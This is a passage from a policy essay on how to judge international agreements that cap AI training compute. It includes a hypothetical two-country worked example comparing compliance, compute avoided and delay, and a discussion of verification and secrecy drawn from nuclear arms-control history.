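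Analysts could compare the AI work an agreement limits with the work it leaves free. Scher and colleagues would exempt specialised systems such as self-driving cars. If general AI slowed sharply after the agreement and specialised AI did not, the limits would be a likely cause. The comparison could be distorted if researchers and chips moved from general to specialised work, so analysts would need records of where both were before the agreement.

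The end of an agreement will also provide evidence, as the burst of battleship building in 1937 did. Finke notes that developers who expect the limits to expire could spend the last months preparing. A surge afterwards would then come partly from work they had saved up, so auditors should keep recording stocks of chips and unfinished projects until the agreement ends.

### A worked example

Suppose that countries A and B agree to train no model with more than 100 units of compute. Without the agreement, each would train a model with 100 units now, 400 in a year and 1,600 in two years. Suppose also that better algorithms triple what developers can do with a unit of compute each year, and that experts consider a model dangerous once it is 144 times as powerful as today's best. Without the agreement, the best models would become 12 times as powerful each year, so both countries would have a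 dangerous model after 24 months.

If both comply, only the algorithms improve, and the countries reach the dangerous level after about 54 months. If B secretly trains with 200 units, it reaches that level after about 47 months.

The breach looks very different depending on the measure:

- **Compliance gap.** B uses twice the permitted compute.
- **Compute avoided.** After two years, the largest models in the two countries would have used 3,200 units between them without the agreement. They use 300 with it, so the agreement has prevented 2,900 of a possible 3,000 units and scores 0.97.
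- **Delay.** The agreement postpones the first dangerous model by 23 months, compared with 30 months if both comply, and scores 0.75.

The agreement looks like a failure when judged by the compliance gap and almost perfect when judged by the compute avoided. The delay gives a result in between because each doubling of compute saves B about 7.6 months, the time algorithms take to double what a unit of compute can do. If B used ten times the limit, the agreement would still have prevented 70 per cent of the possible compute, but only about 5 months of delay would remain.

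The measures can also rank agreements in opposite orders. The table adds a case in which both countries comply but move their idle researchers to algorithms, which then improve fivefold a year. In the last case, B uses four times the permitted compute, but limits on research slow algorithmic improvement to a factor of 1.5 a year.

| Case | B's excess over the limit | Compute avoided after two years | Delay until the first dangerous model |
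|---|---|---|---|
| Both comply | None | 3,000 units | 30 months |
| B cheats | 100% | 2,900 units | 23 months |
| Both comply, but algorithms improve faster | None | 3,000 units | 13 months |
| B cheats more, but research limits work | 300% | 2,700 units | 82 months |

The agreement with the worst breach brings by far the longest delay, and the shortest comes from one that both countries keep perfectly. If the aim were to gain time, judging these agreements by compliance or by compute would lead to the wrong choice.

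The delay depends heavily on the no-agreement baseline, which is why the records of trends and plans matter so much. If a shortage of money would have held the growth in compute to a factor of two a year even without the agreement, both countries would have reached the dangerous level after 33 months instead of 24. The agreement that B violates would then have gained 13 months instead of 23. The length of the delay also doesn't show which country arrives first. Without the agreement, the two countries would have reached the dangerous level together, but by cheating, B reaches it almost eight months before A.

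### How much delay is enough?

People who want to limit AI disagree about what a partly violated agreement would be worth. Much of that disagreement comes from different views on whether harm grows with the number of powerful systems or whether one is enough to cause a catastrophe.

Scher and colleagues hold that one successful violation is enough to defeat an agreement. They write that nobody, anywhere, can be allowed to build superintelligence "even once", and compare its creation to a large nuclear war. On this view, the total compute avoided matters very little, and the delay has to be measured to the date when the first violator succeeds, not to the average date for all parties. They also argue that the danger from hidden chips depends on their number, not just their share of the world's supply. By the end of 2025, smugglers had brought enough chips into China to form about 41,000 groups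 of the largest size that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored.

The view that harm grows with scale fits other dangers better. A country that halves the number of AI systems attacking its computer networks or replacing its workers has probably reduced the damage, even if some remain. Parrack comes close to this position, since he thinks America has enough of an advantage in compute to slow down. If he is right, the United States would have less reason to worry about a rival's secret training run as long as it kept that advantage.

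Amodei's position depends less on scale. He thinks careful choices can make the risks "very small" and that companies should slow down, but he rejects a pause because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Gould and Bostock quote his earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), as saying that "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. They calculate that the waiting period he proposes would gain only about four months, though he would let an agency extend it.

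Lifland doubts that even a year or two would be enough, because he believes researchers need many years to learn how to make superintelligence safe. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he concludes that the two countries probably have to slow down together. An earlier proposal, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), argued that a slowdown in the United States alone would still help somewhat, because the American models that Chinese companies could copy or steal would be less advanced.

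In the worked example, the agreement's success depends on how long safety research takes. Suppose one dangerous model would cause a catastrophe unless researchers had already learned how to make it safe. If they need 40 months, the agreement succeeds despite B's cheating, because the first dangerous model arrives after 47 months. If they need 50 months, the agreement fails because of the cheating. If they need 60 months, it fails even with full compliance.

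In practice, nobody knows how long researchers need. If every length of time up to ten years is equally likely, they have a 20 per cent chance of finishing in time without the agreement, 39 per cent with the cheating and 45 per cent with full compliance. The violated agreement therefore keeps about three-quarters of the benefit of full compliance, so partial compliance can still be valuable even if one system is enough for disaster. Scher and colleagues partly agree. They think a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, but they want a longer one in case the problem is harder.

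The calculation favours the violated agreement by assuming that B would use the safety methods once they existed. A secret project might skip them to save time or avoid attention. Scher and colleagues also recognise that leaders might have to compare the danger of a hidden project with the danger of ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. Leaders could face that choice while the violated agreement was still preventing most of the world's large training runs.

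Another weakness of delay as a measure is that its value depends on how people use the time. In the economic model in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), slower progress gives safety research more time but also exposes people for longer to the risks at each level of capability. In one version, the chance of catastrophe was 75 per cent at full speed. Moving compute from customers to safety research, mostly early on, reduced it to 51 per cent without delaying any advance in capability. The best rule Gan tested that also cut capability research lowered it by at most one more percentage point. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, but they show that an agreement could have a large effect without any delay. Analysts should therefore record how much safety research the parties do as well as how many months they gain.

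### Monitoring and secrecy

All of these measures need information that companies and governments prefer to keep secret. Coe and Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because monitoring can expose a state's weaknesses as well as its compliance, and this applies strongly to AI. Daley illustrates the problem with the 1963 negotiations over a complete ban on nuclear tests. The Soviet Union offered three inspections a year on its territory and the United States wanted seven, because instruments could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. More inspections would have given more certainty about compliance but also more chances to spy. The two countries never agreed, and that year's treaty still allowed underground tests.

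The trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, whose work Daley describes, compare missiles in fixed silos with biotechnology. Silos are large and look like nothing else, so satellites can count them. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or germ weapons, and an inspector who checks it may see commercial secrets unrelated to weapons. Daley places AI between the two. Large data centres are easy to see and use a great deal of power, but the same chips may serve ordinary customers, intelligence agencies and the army. An inspector checking the size of one training run might also learn how quickly the country could mobilise its chips in a crisis.

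Better monitoring tools won't necessarily reduce doubt about compliance. Daley argues that AI which can find a forbidden training run in shared data can also find secrets there, so governments may share less. That leaves more doubt, which opponents can use to demand stricter inspection. Drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, he adds that experts can estimate the chance of missing a violation, but politicians decide how large a chance is acceptable.

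His main remedy is to design monitoring that reveals whether a party complied and as little else as possible, and that lets the inspected party check what the inspectors collected and kept. He admits that nobody knows whether this would work against a determined state. Scher and colleagues would at first give inspectors ongoing physical access to the chips, and they accept that their plan might expose sensitive information.

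High stakes alone may not persuade governments to accept such access. A 2026 analysis in AMC Insights, published by the Alva Myrdal Centre, a Swedish research centre on nuclear disarmament, found only a partial link between how dangerous a weapon is and how strictly treaties verify limits on it. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspectors, and an AI agreement could have the same weakness.

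Secrecy also makes it harder to establish what would have happened without an agreement. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's perplexity scores gave competitors a clearer view of its position, and detailed plans for chips and training runs would reveal much more. An independent body could hold those records in confidence and publish only totals until the details were too old to matter. The parties would have to trust it, but they could start with less sensitive data and test the arrangement before any limits applied. One precedent is the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the verification system for the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests. Daley thinks AI is changing too fast for such a long process and recommends short rounds of joint tests, which companies and governments could begin unofficially.
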